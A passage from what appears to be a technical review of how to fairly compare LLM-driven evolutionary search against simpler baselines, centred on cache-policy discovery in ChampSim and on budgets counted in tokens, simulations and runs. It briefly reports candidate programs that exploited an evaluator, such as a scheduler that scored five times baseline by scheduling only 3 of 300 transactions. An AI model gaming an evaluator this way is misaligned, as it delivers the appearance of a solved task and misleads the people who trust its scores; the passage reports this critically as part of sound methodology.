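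The prompt comparison has the same weakness. A minimal prompt led to a cache policy at 1.053, and a prompt that named published techniques led to one at 1.049. The team recommends minimal prompts, but its best cache policy, at 1.062, came from the longer prompt.

### What counts as an equal budget?

Most studies give each method the same number of candidates, but some candidates take more computation to produce than others. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured this computation in tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Each prompt in an evolutionary search contains a parent program and other earlier work, so one candidate used about six times as many tokens as a program written from the task description alone.

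Oved and colleagues compared three evolutionary systems with independent sampling on five tasks, giving both approaches the same number of tokens. They also removed programs that exploited the evaluator, including a scheduler that scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions. With those programs removed, evolution led by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 comparisons and was slightly behind in one. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it led by 23 to 28%.

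The team's explanation is that a long series of improvements to one good program helps on the Heilbronn problem, while starting fresh works almost as well on the other tasks. The test may also understate evolution's advantage, because evolution's scores were still rising at the largest budget compared, while sampling's had nearly stopped improving.

This result has limited implications for caches, for two reasons. First, a lead of 5% is small for those tasks but would be more than five times Policy31's lead over Mockingjay. Second, a search in ChampSim may spend far more on simulation than on tokens. Candidates from evolutionary search and independent sampling need the same simulations, so counting simulations would favour evolution more than counting tokens does. A report should give both counts.

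The number of runs can also change how systems rank. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) ran three systems 40 times on each task. On a task about sending data between cloud regions, EvoX had the lowest average result, but its best run beat the best run of either other system. Its results varied more, so extra runs helped it more. A claim that one system is better should therefore specify how many runs it assumes the user can do.

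Processor studies have not always kept search budgets equal. Mhapsekar and colleagues compared MOSAIC with their own versions of earlier methods, with a stated budget of 50 rounds each. The earlier methods mostly used one small model, while MOSAIC switched between four, including stronger ones. MOSAIC's best hit rate, 51.1%, came from a run of 275 rounds, after a change of model in round 265. The team reports that substituting a stronger model added only 0.4 points on held-out workloads, so the models may explain little of MOSAIC's advantage. Running the earlier methods with the same four models for the same number of rounds would show whether they could match MOSAIC's result.

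### When a more elaborate search helps

Some comparisons with equal budgets do favour an elaborate method. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a search for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Each method used the same model, prompt and evaluator, and had ten runs of 64 proposals. Evolution kept improving with more proposals, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few.

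In *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization*, Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested Engram, a system in which each agent runs experiments and leaves notes for the next. With the same model, Engram beat OpenEvolve on seven of nine computer-systems problems and matched it on the other two. In the main case studies, each method had ten runs of 100 evaluations. The budget counted evaluations, not tokens, so Engram may have used more model time.

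A search without a language model can also be competitive. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) reports a search for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. A genetic algorithm, which changes and recombines candidates at random, scored 1,037 on the study's main measure with 14,000 evaluations, while the language model's search scored 704 with 213,000. The two methods had different feedback, and a faulty estimate had inflated the scores that guided the language model, so the paper cautions against a stronger conclusion. The genetic algorithm also used the same representation as the language model, so it depended on someone having chosen a good one.

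None of these studies compared independent sampling with evolution on cache policies. Evolution may help more there, because Mockingjay is already well optimised and a single edit may rarely improve it much. Policy31's ablation also suggests this, since two of its mechanisms seemed to help only in combination with the others. The comparison still needs to be run.

### A fair comparison in ChampSim

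A team could compare four methods, each of which adds one thing to the method before it:

| Method | What a gain over the previous row would credit |
|---|---|
| Mockingjay as published | – |
| Mockingjay with its constants tuned by an ordinary optimiser | Tuning |
| Independent edits, in which the model sees Mockingjay but no earlier candidates | New logic written by the model |
| The full evolutionary search | Learning from earlier candidates |

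All methods should have the same storage limit, workloads, evaluator and number of simulations. The last two methods should also share the same model and task prompt, and any tuning of their winning programs should count towards their budgets. The team should test the winner of every run on workloads that no method used and report all the results, because comparing only the best runs would favour the method whose results varied most.

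The number of runs needed to compare two methods depends on how much the results vary. In Agentic Architect, the results for the four models have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, partly because the models differ. If repeated runs of one method varied as much, a difference of less than 0.7 points between two methods could easily be chance with five runs each. With ten runs each, the same would be true of differences below about 0.45 points.

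Most teams could not afford ten searches of 18 days each. They could compare the methods using shorter searches, although the ranking might change in longer ones. A team that can run only one long search can still tune the seed program. If the evolved policy beats the tuned seed on new workloads, the team can claim that its search found a better policy, but not that another kind of search would have failed to find one.
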